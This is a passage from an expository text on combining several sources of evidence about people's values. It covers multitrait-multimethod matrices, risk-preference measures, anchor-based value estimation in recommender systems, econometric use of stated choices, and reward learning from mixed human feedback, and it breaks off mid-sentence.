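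Stegenga (2012), in *Rerum Concordia Discors*, objects that evidence seldom agrees. Clinicians who have watched many influenza outbreaks tend to think the virus spreads by close contact, while mathematical models and some experiments suggest that it travels through the air. Each side has several kinds of evidence, and this variety causes the difficulty, so Stegenga calls robustness "worse than useless" in such cases. Different kinds of evidence may also be hard to compare. For example, Alice's prices, ratings and grimaces can't agree or disagree until each has an observation model. Heesen and colleagues reply that a vote can also handle disagreement, and *Robust and Discordant Evidence* (2022) defends agreement as a goal for researchers. Stegenga's premise holds for values, where conflict between sources is the usual reason for collecting several.

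Stegenga also suggests treating two methods as independent when their *doubtful* assumptions differ, since any two methods share some assumptions. To trust Alice's choices, an observer has to assume that she isn't giving in to temptation, and to trust her statements, that she isn't trying to impress anyone. If both sources favor the soup, two unrelated assumptions would have to fail on the same dish for both to be wrong. But Stegenga and Menon warn in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* that methods that rest on different materials or theories can still have statistically related errors. For example, a fashionable dish might be both tempting and impressive, which could make both assumptions fail together.

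Schupbach, in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, doubts that statistical independence is the right idea and prefers an account in which varied evidence helps by eliminating rival explanations. This is probably the most practical approach for someone studying values, because they can rarely establish that two sources are independent in every respect. They can, however, name a particular reason the sources might agree, such as the presence of an audience, and look for evidence that would be different if that were the reason.

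### Measuring two values at once

The psychologists Campbell and Fiske proposed a way to look for such evidence using correlations alone. Researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and put all the correlations in a table called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. If two methods agree because they both measure the same trait, they shouldn't agree when one measures that trait and the other measures an unrelated trait.

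Suppose an observer scores many of the café's customers on how much they value health and how much they value thrift, using their statements, comparisons and choices. The correlations are now across people, not dishes. The two values are in fact unrelated, but customers who want to look sensible exaggerate both whenever somebody asks them a question. The numbers in parentheses are reliabilities, the correlations between two uses of the same measure.

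| | Health, statements | Thrift, statements | Health, comparisons | Thrift, comparisons | Health, choices | Thrift, choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, statements | (0.80) | | | | | |
| Thrift, statements | 0.36 | (0.80) | | | | |
| Health, comparisons | 0.66 | 0.30 | (0.75) | | | |
| Thrift, comparisons | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.25 | (0.75) | | |
| Health, choices | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.00 | (0.70) | |
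| Thrift, choices | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.00 | (0.70) |

Measuring thrift as well as health reveals a bias that would be easy to miss from the health correlations alone, which look encouraging (0.66, 0.42 and 0.42). Statements about health and statements about thrift have a correlation of 0.36, but choices show no relation between the two values, so something else must be influencing the statements. Statements about health also have a correlation of 0.30 with comparisons about thrift. These measures share neither a value nor a method, so the bias must affect both statements and comparisons.

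The matrix can also help correct the error. With health alone, the three-source formula gives loadings of 0.81 for statements, 0.81 for comparisons and 0.52 for choices. If the observer takes the 0.30 as the size of the shared bias and subtracts it from 0.66, the loadings become 0.60, 0.60 and 0.70, which makes choices the best source instead of the worst.

The subtraction assumes that the wish to look sensible exaggerates both values equally and that health and thrift are unrelated. If thrifty people did care more about their health, or if all three sources shared one bias, the correlations between health and thrift would rise for every source, and the observer couldn't tell from the matrix which explanation was right. A bias that affects only one of the values, such as a mistaken belief about avocados, wouldn't show up. The observer therefore needs to pair the value of interest with one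 that has no obvious connection to it but that the suspected bias would also distort. Survey researchers have applied a statistical version of this approach to thousands of questions, usually with at least three traits and three methods.

### Changing one error at a time

An observer who can intervene can change something that should affect an error but not what the person values, and see which sources give different results. The observer then doesn't have to infer a shared bias from correlations.

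| Change | Error it should reduce | Sources it should move | How it might also change what Alice wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Wish to look good | Statements, comparisons | She may enjoy sharing her tastes with friends |
| Real stakes | Lack of consequences | Statements, comparisons | A real price brings in how much money she has that day |
| Delay between choosing and eating | Temptation, passing mood | Choices | She may want something different by Friday |

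Questioning Alice in private could expose the bias that a health-conscious friend added to her statements and comparisons, which an observer with only three sources could not detect. If the observer asks the same questions again with nobody else present, the covariance of those two sources falls from 0.76 to 0.56, while the other covariances don't change. The fall of 0.20 directly measures the shared bias. To make sure that nothing else has changed, the observer should randomly choose which questions Alice answers in company and which alone.

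Experiments can also detect a constant bias, which doesn't show up in covariances. If Alice's stated price for each dish falls by two dollars once she has to pay it, the change in her average price reveals the bias. The comparisons of hypothetical and real payments were experiments of this kind.

False beliefs need a different test because a single one can affect every source. If Alice's choices, statements, comparisons, reactions and corrections all favor the soup until the observer tells her that the café uses chicken stock, and all go against it afterward, their earlier agreement came from one false belief and was no stronger evidence than a single source.

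An experiment cannot show which condition brings Alice's answers closer to her values. If she praises toast in company and cake when she is alone, trusting the private answer, as most people would, is a normative assumption, because some people think more carefully about what they want when others are listening. If her answers don't change, the result is also ambiguous, since she may not believe that they are anonymous. One safeguard is to include a question on which most people are known to exaggerate, such as how often they exercise. If anonymity doesn't change those answers either, the test was too weak.

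### Predicting a source that the model has not seen

When experiments are impractical, an observer can fit a model to some of the sources and use it to predict another. Suppose the observer fits the independence model to the statements, comparisons and choices Alice made with her friend present, and holds back her corrections. Because of the shared bias, the model predicts that the covariance between statements and corrections will be 1.8 times the covariance between choices and corrections, but the actual ratio is 1.3. For this simple model, the test gives the same information as the four-source equalities, but it also works for complicated models that have no such equalities.

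The observer has to choose the held-back source carefully. If the observer held back Alice's comparisons, her statements would predict them very well, partly because both reflect her wish to look sensible, and a model that had learned this bias would score well. Corrections are less prone to this problem, but Alice's aversion to effort may affect both them and her choices. The best source to hold back is one whose likely errors differ from those of all the others. Even then, a good prediction shows only that the model has captured something the sources have in common. In the simulations by Shah and colleagues, the network that predicted behavior better had inferred much worse rewards.

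### The case of risk preference

Nobody seems to have run all these checks on one person's values, but psychologists and economists have studied one preference, the willingness to take risks, with an unusual number of measures. Researchers disagree about how to measure it. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 39 measures to 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin, in day-long sessions. In 22 of the measures, people reported their attitude to risk, such as whether they generally take risks or avoid them. Nine came from choice tasks, most of which paid real money, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon that might burst. In the other eight, people reported how often they did risky things like smoking, gambling and taking drugs.

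Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, later collected 358 measures from 57 samples with 579,114 respondents in all, and could calculate correlations between measures in 49 of the samples. These are the average correlations in the two studies:

| Pair of measures | Basel and Berlin | Meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
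| Two self-reports of attitude | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Two reports of risky activities | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Two choice tasks | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Self-report and risky activities | 0.13 | About 0.1 or less |
| Self-report and choice task | 0.06 | About 0.1 or less |
| Choice task and risky activities | 0.03 | About 0.1 or less |

Across all pairs, the meta-analysis found an average correlation of 0.17. A common rule of thumb, which *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites, is that two measures of the same thing should have a correlation of at least 0.5. When Frey and colleagues ranked each participant on every choice task and averaged the ranks, the averages looked almost like those from randomly assigned ranks. A person's boldness in the balloon task therefore predicts very little about their choices in the lottery tasks.

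The self-reports did better. Frey and colleagues extracted a general factor of risk preference from the 39 measures, much as psychologists extract general intelligence from a set of tests. According to *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used*, the factor accounts for 61% of the variance that their model explains, and it had a retest reliability of 0.85 among 109 people retested after six months. But it rests mainly on self-reports and reports of risky activities. Both come from questionnaires, so some of what they share may be a way of answering, such as a wish to seem adventurous. The factor's stability doesn't rule this out, because someone who exaggerates once will probably exaggerate again six months later.

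The meta-analysis provides a partial check because it somewhat resembles a matrix of traits and methods, with areas of life such as health or investment in place of traits. Two measures agreed more if they were of the same type, which explained 7.5% of the differences between correlations, and if they concerned the same area of life, which explained 11.2%. So both the method and the content of the questions mattered, and the content probably mattered a little more.

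### Bad measures or several preferences

Noise is the most obvious explanation for the low agreement. Bagaïni and colleagues estimated the reliability of choice tasks at only 0.25, compared with 0.61 for self-reports, and noisy measures can't have a high correlation with anything. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For a self-report and a choice task with a correlation of 0.1, this gives

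0.1 ÷ √(0.61 × 0.25) ≈ 0.26,

which is still far below 0.5. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the differences in agreement, so noise is unlikely to be the main reason why self-reports and choice tasks disagree.

It may better explain the disagreement among choice tasks. The same correction raises their average correlation in the meta-analysis from 0.20 to 0.80, which would mean that the tasks measure nearly the same thing, but very badly. However, it raises the 0.08 correlation from Basel and Berlin only to 0.32. These corrections are rough because the averages come from different sets of measures, and the two results don't settle whether the tasks have much in common.

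Choice tasks may also measure things that aren't preferences. Bagaïni and colleagues mention skill with numbers, and suggest that a tightly structured task may leave little room for people's usual tendencies. In *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023) found in two large data sets that people with better working memory and number skills reported slightly more tolerance of risk. Choice tasks showed no such link on average, but the results varied widely between tasks, and how each task presented its options helped explain the variation. If the layout of a task changes who looks cautious, at least some of the tasks are biased.

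The other possibility is that "risk preference" is several preferences with one name. As Frey and colleagues explain, economists usually mean variation in how much money a person might end up with, while psychologists and clinicians mean behavior that could do harm. Someone could enjoy rock climbing and hate gambling. If so, the measures differ because they are evidence about different values, and we would expect the higher correlations within each area of life. Reports of risky activities also depend on opportunity, since a person without a car can't drive recklessly.

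Low agreement alone doesn't show which of these explanations is correct. *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited* argues that choices made under different methods are inconsistent only relative to a theory, which has to assume that people have stable preferences unaffected by the method of asking. Retesting can help, because a measure is noisy if its results change from one test to the next. But if its results are stable and differ from those of other measures, it could reflect either a separate preference or a stable bias, such as difficulty with percentages. To distinguish these, researchers could present the same gamble in a simpler format. If people who are poor at arithmetic then choose differently, the original task partly measured arithmetic skill. Researchers could also test what the measure predicts outside the laboratory. Bagaïni and colleagues recommend using objective records,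 such as hospital visits and investment portfolios, rather than more questionnaires.

Low agreement is still more informative than high agreement in one respect, because a bias that pushes two sources in the same direction can make them agree but can't make them disagree. A correlation of 0.06 therefore means that at least one of the two measures has a loading below 0.25 on whatever value they have in common, unless their errors push in opposite directions. For example, investment firms often use self-reports to judge how much risk a client wants to take. If a firm added a lottery task and averaged the two scores, it would be treating them as measures of a single preference when they have almost nothing in common. It would do better to keep the scores separate until it knew which one predicts how clients react when they lose money.

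## Using one source to correct another

An observer can assume in advance how one source, called an anchor, relates to the value, and then use it to interpret the others. For example, an investment firm uses clients' reactions to losses as an anchor when it checks which risk score predicts them. This approach assumes less than full conditional independence, because the other sources can share errors with one another as long as the anchor doesn't share them too. Computer scientists have used explicit feedback as an anchor for interpreting clicks, and economists have used what people say to improve their analysis of what people do.

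### How an anchor works

Milli and colleagues developed the anchor method for online recommender systems in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*. Each item either has value for the user (V = 1) or doesn't (V = 0). The anchor, A, is strong explicit feedback, such as reporting a post, and B is all the other recorded behaviors. The observer first draws arrows showing which behaviors directly influence which others. The behaviors with arrows into the anchor are its parents, written Pa(A).

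The method makes three assumptions about the anchor. It must respond to value, so that whatever else users have done, they use it at different rates for items they value and items they don't:

For every pattern of behavior b, the probability that A = 1 given B = b is different when V = 1 than when V = 0.

No arrow may lead from the anchor to another behavior. Once the observer knows the value and the anchor's parents, the remaining behaviors then give no further information about the anchor:

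P(A | V, B) = P(A | V, Pa(A)).

Finally, when somebody does use the anchor, it must mean the same thing whatever they did beforehand:

P(V = 1 | A = 1, Pa(A)) = P(V = 1 | A = 1).

For each pattern b, the observer can count how often it occurs with the anchor and without it. Each count mixes valued and unvalued items:

P(b, A = 0) = P(A = 0 | b, V = 0) × P(b, V = 0) + P(A = 0 | b, V = 1) × P(b, V = 1)

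P(b, A = 1) = P(A = 1 | b, V = 0) × P(b, V = 0) + P(A = 1 | b, V = 1) × P(b, V = 1).

In matrix form this is z = Mμ, where z holds the two observed frequencies, M holds the four rates at which people use or don't use the anchor, and μ holds the two unknown frequencies. Under the first assumption, M has an inverse, so μ = M⁻¹z. Dividing P(b, V = 1) by P(b) then gives the probability that the user values an item given behavior b.

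Suppose a waiter has brought Alice 1,000 dishes over the years without asking, and the anchor is sending a dish back. She has sent back 100, and the observer assumes that she wanted none of those and half of all the dishes. She therefore returns 100 of 500 unwanted dishes, or 20%. She also praised 400 dishes as they arrived, and later returned 30 of them. If praise has no influence on returns, the two equations for praised dishes are

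370 = 0.8 × unwanted + 1 × wanted

30 = 0.2 × unwanted + 0 × wanted.

The second gives 150 unwanted dishes, and the first then gives 250 wanted ones, so Alice wanted 62.5% of the dishes she praised. She returned 70 of the other 600 dishes, and the same steps show that she wanted about 42% of those 600.

When people never use the anchor on something they value, and nothing but value influences it, the whole calculation reduces to one line:

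P(V = 0 | b) = P(V = 0) × P(A = 1 | b) ÷ P(A = 1).

Alice returns 7.5% of praised dishes and 10% of all dishes, so the chance that she didn't want a praised dish is 0.5 × 0.75, or 37.5%. The assumption that she wants half of all dishes affects the estimates but not their order. If the observer assumed 70% instead, the chance that she wanted a dish would be 77.5% for praised dishes and 65% for the others.

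The observer could also include Alice's choices and comparisons, even if they shared biases with her praise, because each combination of behaviors gets its own pair of equations. But a bias that links any of these behaviors to the anchor can reverse the conclusion. Suppose politeness makes Alice less likely to return dishes she has praised, so that she returns 10% of the unwanted dishes she praised and 35% of the unwanted dishes she didn't. The waiter's counts stay the same, but they now imply that she wanted 25% of the dishes she praised and 67% of the rest. An observer who suspects this bias can draw an arrow from praise to returns, but the calculation then requires knowing how often she praises wanted and unwanted dishes, which is much of what the observer was trying to find out.

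### "See less often" on Twitter

Milli and colleagues applied the method to three days of data on notifications that Twitter sent to millions of users, such as a message that several people had liked a tweet. Users could open a notification from their phone's home screen or click on it inside the app, and then reply, retweet, watch a video and so on. Inside the app they could also press "See less often", which served as the anchor. The researchers assumed that nobody presses this button for a notification they value, and that users value half of all notifications. They used three networks to estimate the probability that a user valued a notification given each behavior.

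| Behavior | All behaviors independent given value | Required steps linked | Clicking and opening also linked to the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opting out of notifications | −99.74 | −0.93 | −0.07 |
| Clicking | −1.19 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Opening | −0.37 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Replying | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Favoriting | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Retweeting | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.96 |

The network that assumed independence gave impossible negative probabilities for eight of the 13 behaviors. In the one-line formula, a result of −1.19 for clicking means that people pressed the button about 4.4 times as often on notifications they had clicked as on notifications in general. If half of all notifications lack value, that ratio can be at most two under the network's assumptions.

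The next network added the steps that Twitter's design required, such as opening a notification before replying to the tweet. This removed every negative figure except the one for opting out, but nine of the 13 behaviors still came out below 0.5, which would make most engagement evidence against value. The researchers realized that people often click on a notification to find out what it is before pressing the button to see fewer like it. Clicking therefore makes pressing the button more likely without making the notification any worse. Once the researchers added arrows from clicking and opening to the button, every behavior except opting out raised the probability of value.

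The final network also captured a pattern that a fixed weight for each behavior would miss. A long stay in the app gave a probability of 0.91 if the user opened the notification from the home screen, but only 0.64 if they clicked it inside the app. This is plausible, since people already in the app may have stayed for other reasons.

These results are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers expected engagement to indicate value, rejected a network that contradicted this, and kept one that agreed. Their reason for the extra arrows is good, but the agreement isn't an independent test. They checked the figures only against their expectations about the behaviors, and left a comparison with users' survey answers for later.

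The figure for clicking, 0.65, comes from the researchers' comparison of random and algorithmically chosen recommendations rather than from the button. Because clicking is a parent of the anchor, they had to supply how often users clicked on notifications they valued and on those they didn't. They estimated these rates by assuming that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. On that assumption, 0.65 corresponds to users clicking on random notifications about 70% as often as on chosen ones. If users in fact valued a quarter of the random notifications, the same click rates would give 0.80.

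The 0.93 for replying is also doubtful. Epstein and colleagues found almost no relation between X users' stated values and the posts those users replied to. Replies to notifications may be friendlier than replies to posts in the feed. But someone who enjoys a quarrel, or feels unable to leave one, has little reason to press "See less often", so the method will count their angry replies as signs of value.

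### How the choice of anchor partly defines value

Milli and colleagues say that the anchor and the network together define "value". In the simplest case, where only value influences the anchor, the probability of value depends only on how rarely people press the button after a given behavior. "Value" then means something close to "not worth complaining about". The researchers rejected favoriting a tweet as the anchor, although it is a positive signal, because people also favorite tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

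*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop where participants from seven large platforms discussed buttons of this kind. Most of the platforms reported that only a few percent of users use such controls, apart from following accounts. But when people do use negative controls, the results agree well with surveys about individual posts and with other measures of quality. In a 2022 Facebook analysis cited in the paper, ranking posts partly by predicted use of the small "X" in the corner raised scores on a "worth your time" survey by 3.3%.

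Rare use of the button isn't a problem in itself, because the method doesn't treat not pressing it as approval. But the method assumes that pressing the button depends only on value and the listed parents. Cunningham and colleagues note that some people use controls much more than others, and that some report or block posts strategically to affect what other users see. If experienced users both reply more and are more likely to know where the button is, the two behaviors will be correlated for a reason other than value, and replies will look worse than they are.

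TikTok's equivalent button is hard to find, because users have to hold a finger on the video or look in the "Share" menu. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested the button by creating accounts that watched videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting, then making copies with identical histories. Some copies skipped further videos on the topic, while others watched them and then marked them "Not Interested". Marking usually reduced the number of videos on the topic more than skipping did. But when accounts started watching such videos again without marking them, many feeds filled back up with the topic, though this happened less often for sports betting. TikTok's algorithm evidently lets later watching outweigh an earlier "Not Interested", whereas someone trying to give up betting videos would probably want the "Not Interested" to count for more.

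Other platforms now use survey answers as the anchor. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking randomly selected users how well a video they have just seen matches their interests. Random selection prevents a few very active people from supplying most of the answers, and Meta also weights the answers to correct for people who don't respond. Judged by these answers, Meta's earlier rules for inferring interest had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that just under half of the videos they identified as interesting to a user were. A model trained on the answers reached 63.2%, and in a test on over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%. Because the survey supplied both the training data and these measures of success, the results show only that Meta got better at predicting and raising answers to that one question.

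A different question would have produced a different model. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance*, who also work at Meta, compared three questions about recommended videos:

- whether the video matched the user's interests
- whether it was worth their time
- how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it

Answers to the last question had a correlation of 0.58 with answers about interests and 0.63 with answers about time well spent. These correlations are fairly strong, but the answers could still differ considerably for particular kinds of video. Bakhshi and colleagues favored the question about returning because it best predicted whether people came back the next day. That makes it a sensible anchor for a platform that wants people to return, but for someone who wishes they used the platform less, it would count the feed's pull on them as part of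 its value.

An anchor can also have the smaller job of fixing which end of a scale is positive. In *Mend the Measurement Gap*, Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026) infer three hidden quantities from behavior on YouTube Shorts: how much of a video people watch, how actively they respond, and whether the response is positive or negative. They use survey answers and negative feedback to fix the sign of the last scale, because covariances leave it ambiguous. For the rest, the model relies on conditional independence, given the hidden quantities, the length of the video, the user's habits and the session. In a 14-day test, the new scores raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%. Chang and colleagues don't use the activity score for ranking, because a strong tendency to respond isn't evidence of liking unless its direction is known.

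Even a good anchor leaves two problems. First, *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* treats each item as either valued or not, so it can't represent one that is partly worthwhile and partly tempting. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) estimates the two parts separately, but this requires explicit feedback about both the items and what people would otherwise be doing. Second, once a platform rewards a behavior, content producers will try to get more of it from users, and the behavior may stop being a good anchor. *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) therefore considers both how well each behavior indicates value and how easily producers can manipulate it.

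### Sorting people by what they say

Méango and colleagues use people's statements, assuming only that people who would choose differently also answer differently. The statements don't have to be accurate. In one of their examples, researchers ask job-seekers how likely they would be to accept various jobs. One person answers 90% for every job, and another answers 90% when the wage is high and 10% when it is low. Both may be exaggerating, but the second is more sensitive to pay.

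The method addresses a common problem with data on actual choices. For example, comparing sick people with healthy ones could give a misleading picture of how poor health affects whether people work, because the two groups may have differed already. In the retirement data that Méango and colleagues study, 15% of the people who reported poor health in 2018 were already out of work in 2016, compared with 7% of the others.

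Let X be a person's health, let D = 1 if they end up out of work, and let D(x) be what would happen if their health were x. Their hidden traits, such as a taste for leisure, are η. Before the outcome is known, they state their chance of being out of work under several health scenarios, and P is the list of their answers. The first assumption is that among people with the same hidden traits, actual health is unrelated to what they would do in any given state of health:

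D(x) ⊥ X | η,

where ⊥ means "is independent of". The second is that the answers reveal the traits. If m(x, η) is the chance that a person with traits η states for health x, there must be scenarios x₁ to x_d for which the map

η → ( m(x₁, η), …, m(x_d, η) )

is continuous and never gives the same answers for two different sets of traits. The third, called overlap, is that every kind of answer found in the population also occurs among people in each state of health. Under these assumptions, the share of people who would be out of work if everyone had health x is

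μ(x) = ∫ E[ D | X = x, P = p ] dF(p),

where F is the distribution of answers in the whole population. In words, the researchers group people who gave the same answers, find the share out of work among those in each group who really have health x, and average these shares using the size of each group in the population.

In an invented example, half of 1,000 workers are keen on their jobs and half are reluctant, but the researchers can't directly observe which are which.

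| | Keen | Reluctant |
|---|---|---|
| Number in poor health | 50 | 150 |
| Number in good health | 450 | 350 |
| Stated chance of stopping work in poor health | 30% | 80% |
| Actual share who stop in poor health | 15% | 45% |
| Stated chance of stopping work in good health | 5% | 25% |
| Actual share who stop in good health | 5% | 25% |

If the workers' answers were accurate, poor health would raise the chance of stopping work by 40 percentage points, from 15% to 55%. A simple comparison of sick and healthy workers gives about 24 points, which is also too high, because reluctant workers fall ill more often. The researchers can instead use the answers to sort the workers into two groups. In the first group, 15% of the sick and 5% of the healthy stop working. In the second, 45% of the sick and 25% of the healthy do. Averaging the two groups gives 30% for the sick and 15% for the healthy, so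 the true effect is 15 points. The exaggeration in the answers doesn't bias this result, because the researchers use the answers only to tell the groups apart.

The second assumption fails if embarrassment makes different people give the same answers. If every reluctant worker answered as the keen workers do, everyone would be in one group and the method would return the misleading 24 points. Rounding can cause a similar problem. Méango and colleagues prove that when a survey records only ranges, such as 20–40%, the answers generally add almost nothing to what actual choices show, unless researchers make further assumptions about how choices vary with the answers. An exception is when everyone with health x in a given range makes the same decision.

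### When statements and choices come from different people

Researchers often ask one group of people about hypothetical choices and observe the actual choices of another. They sometimes do this deliberately, because answering a survey can change what people do later. With separate groups, they know how answers are distributed among sick people and what share of sick people stop working, but not which answers go with which decisions, so the data give a range for μ(x) instead of a single number.

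In the example, 75 of the 200 sick workers stop. At one extreme, all 75 are reluctant, so half of the 150 reluctant sick workers stop and none of the keen ones do. Averaging over the population gives 25%. At the other extreme, all 50 keen workers stop along with 25 reluctant ones, which gives 58%. The true figure of 30% lies between these bounds. In general, the researchers weight each person with health x by

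h(p) = f(p) ÷ f(p | X = x),

the frequency of that person's answers in the whole population divided by their frequency among people with health x. The quantity of interest is then μ(x) = E[ D × h(P) | X = x ]. To get the lower bound, they assign the observed decisions to stop to the people with the smallest weights, and to get the upper bound, to those with the largest. The result can never be further from the simple average than the total variation distance between the two distributions of answers:

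| μ(x) − E[ D | X = x ] | ≤ ½ ∫ | f(p) − f(p | X = x) | dp.

If sick people give the same answers as everyone else, this distance is zero and the bounds shrink to a single number.

The upper bound of 58% in the example is hard to believe because it requires the people who said they would probably carry on to be the ones who stopped. If the researchers assume that reluctant workers are at least as likely to stop as keen ones, the upper bound falls to 37.5%. In a simulated population, Méango and colleagues found that actual choices alone put one such quantity between 29% and 79%. Adding the stated answers and the respondents' gender narrowed the range to 41–74%. Further assumptions, including a fairly strong link between answers and decisions, narrowed it to 64–72%.

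### Health and retirement

The real data come from the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running American survey. In 2016, people in a random subsample reported how likely they were to be working for pay in two years if their health was good and if it was poor. The 2018 survey recorded their actual health and employment. Méango and colleagues studied people aged 50 to 65 who were in the labor force in 2016, and estimated how many percentage points poor health adds to the chance of being out of work. Standard errors are in parentheses.

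| Age | Statements taken literally | Actual choices | Actual choices, with stated answers held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24.2 (0.9) | 15.8 (1.5) | 13.8 (4.2) |
| 50–59 | 24.0 (1.0) | 18.2 (1.7) | 16.3 (5.1) |
| 60–65 | 24.9 (1.7) | 10.8 (3.1) | 11.6 (9.2) |

People overestimated the effect most when close to retirement age. Holding their answers fixed lowered the estimate from actual choices by only two points, well within the margin of error. When the researchers treated the statements and choices as coming from different people, the 95% confidence region for the effect ran from about 4 to 23 points. They regard that region as exploratory because their statistical theory covers only the simplest version of the bounds.

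The small correction could mean that hidden traits matter little here once people have fallen ill, or that the answers didn't reveal those traits. As the invented example shows, the method returns the uncorrected figure when people's answers fail to separate them, and Méango and colleagues accept that the similar estimates don't validate their assumption. One reason for doubt is that at least half of the respondents put their chance of working in good health at 100%, so only their answers about poor health could tell them apart. People also reported their own health at the same time as their employment. If losing a job makes people feel less healthy, or describe themselves that way, all the estimates based on actual choices could be too high.

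Earlier methods assumed a tighter link between what people say and what they choose. Méango and colleagues mention models by Morikawa and colleagues (2002), Pantano and Zheng (2013), and Giustinelli and Shapiro (2024), which limit how far the utilities behind people's statements can differ from those behind their choices. A utility is a number for how much a person wants an option, so these models assume that someone who says health matters a great deal to their work will act on it to a related degree. Other models assume that poor information explains the whole gap between words and actions. Méango and colleagues' method avoids these restrictions and works even if people exaggerate by different amounts, as long as their answers still distinguish them from one another.

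Méango and colleagues need to observe some people actually choosing under each condition they study. This makes their method safer for measuring how people respond to illness, but it also means the method can't predict responses to a policy nobody has tried, such as a new kind of pension. The older models can use statements to make that prediction, provided the economist has linked the utilities correctly.

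### Predicted choices and values

The econometric method is designed to estimate D(x), what would happen if a person's circumstances were different. In the retirement study, what happens isn't always the person's choice. In 2018, 18% of respondents were not working but only 13% had left the labor force, so more than a quarter of the people without work were looking for a job or temporarily laid off. The estimate that poor health adds 14 points doesn't distinguish a tired man who is glad to stop working from one who wanted to continue and couldn't.

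The same is true when people do choose. Suppose the owner of Alice's café wants to know whether putting cakes on the counter makes customers buy more of them. The owner could ask customers what they would order with and without the display, sort them by their answers and compare their actual purchases. If the assumptions held, the owner would learn that the display raises cake purchases by, say, 20 points. A weakness for cake and a real love of it would both be among the hidden traits that the method holds fixed, because both help to predict what people buy. The 20-point figure would be correct whether customers were getting what they wanted or giving in to temptation.

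With an anchor, an observer could draw the opposite conclusion from the same customers. Customers might, for example, be able to press a button on the way out if they regretted a purchase. If many pressed it after buying cake from the counter, the observer would count those purchases as evidence of a bias in choices. People who use the term "hypothetical bias", by contrast, assume that the error is in the statements. That assumption is reasonable for a pension fund that needs to know how many people will stop working, since it has to pay them whether or not they are glad they stopped, but it would be a poor basis for advising any of them to retire.

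The owner could change the outcome in the formula from whether customers buy cake to whether they are glad of it a week later. If the same assumptions held for the new outcome, the same calculation would show how the display affects customers' later satisfaction. But the owner would then rely on what customers remember and report after a week. Treating those reports as closer to customers' values than their purchases is a normative assumption, which sorting customers by their answers does not support.

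## Learning one reward function from several kinds of feedback

In most machine learning research on combining sources, the learner treats every source as evidence about one reward function and searches for the function that best explains all of them, without using an anchor. Much of this work comes from robotics and simulated games. Its usual sources are demonstrations (a person shows the machine what to do), stops (a person halts the machine), comparisons, corrections and ratings.

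Researchers often start with demonstrations and then refine the result with comparisons. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (2024) traces this combination to Ibarz and colleagues (2018) and notes that using both typically works much better than using either alone. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes other approaches, which add a weak source, such as stops, to a main one or merge several full sources at once.

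### Feedback as a choice among options

The framework behind most of these methods comes from Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They treat every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, even if the person never sees the options laid out. A grounding function, ψ, translates each option into the behavior it stands for, so that the reward function *r* can score it. The probability that the person picks option *c* is

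P(c | r) = exp( β × r(ψ(c)) ) ÷ Σ exp( β × r(ψ(c′)) ),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. The rationality level β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At zero, they pick at random. With two options, this is the noisily rational model from Alice's choice between cake and toast, with β in place of *k*.

Alice's soup, which she wants to have a spiciness of 3 out of 10, can illustrate three kinds of feedback.

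| Feedback | What happens | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | She prefers a soup of 2 to a soup of 5 | The two soups | That soup |
| Correction | An assistant proposes 7 and she changes it to 4 | Every level from 0 to 10 | A soup of that level |
| Stop | A cook is adding chili up to 7 and she says "stop" at 4 | Saying "stop" or saying nothing | A soup of 4, or a soup of 7 |

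Suppose the learner is given the formula for Alice's reward from a soup of spiciness *x*, −(x − w)², but not her ideal level *w*. It sets β to 1 and starts by giving every whole-number *w* from 0 to 10 equal probability. The correction alone makes 4 the most probable ideal, at 56%. This is wrong because Alice settled for 4 only to save effort, which the formula leaves out. The comparison makes any ideal above 3.5 unlikely, and the stop makes any ideal above 5.5 unlikely.

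Statements fit the framework too. If someone tells a robot not to go into the water, the robot could obey by never moving. But the person could have said "stay still" and didn't, so a learner that considers the other available instructions can infer that they want the robot to go somewhere. The framework treats praise and punishment as a choice between what the robot did and what the person expected it to do, because experiments have found that people reward and punish relative to their expectations.

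In many of these cases, researchers have to guess which options the person was choosing from. If Alice thinks the kitchen makes only mild, medium and hot soup, she may ask for "medium" when she would have preferred something between mild and medium. A learner that models her as choosing from eleven levels will wrongly infer that medium is the one she likes best. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess can lead to a worse reward function.

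Emotional reactions are harder to fit in, because Alice doesn't choose to wince. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, Cui and colleagues (2021) took a different approach to facial expressions and gestures. They gave people incentives to pursue a known objective, recorded their reactions, and learned how the reactions related to the reward. This method uses data instead of an assumption about choice, but the data come from people pursuing a goal the researchers gave them.

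### What multiplying the likelihoods assumes

To combine several pieces of feedback, Jeon and colleagues multiply their probabilities:

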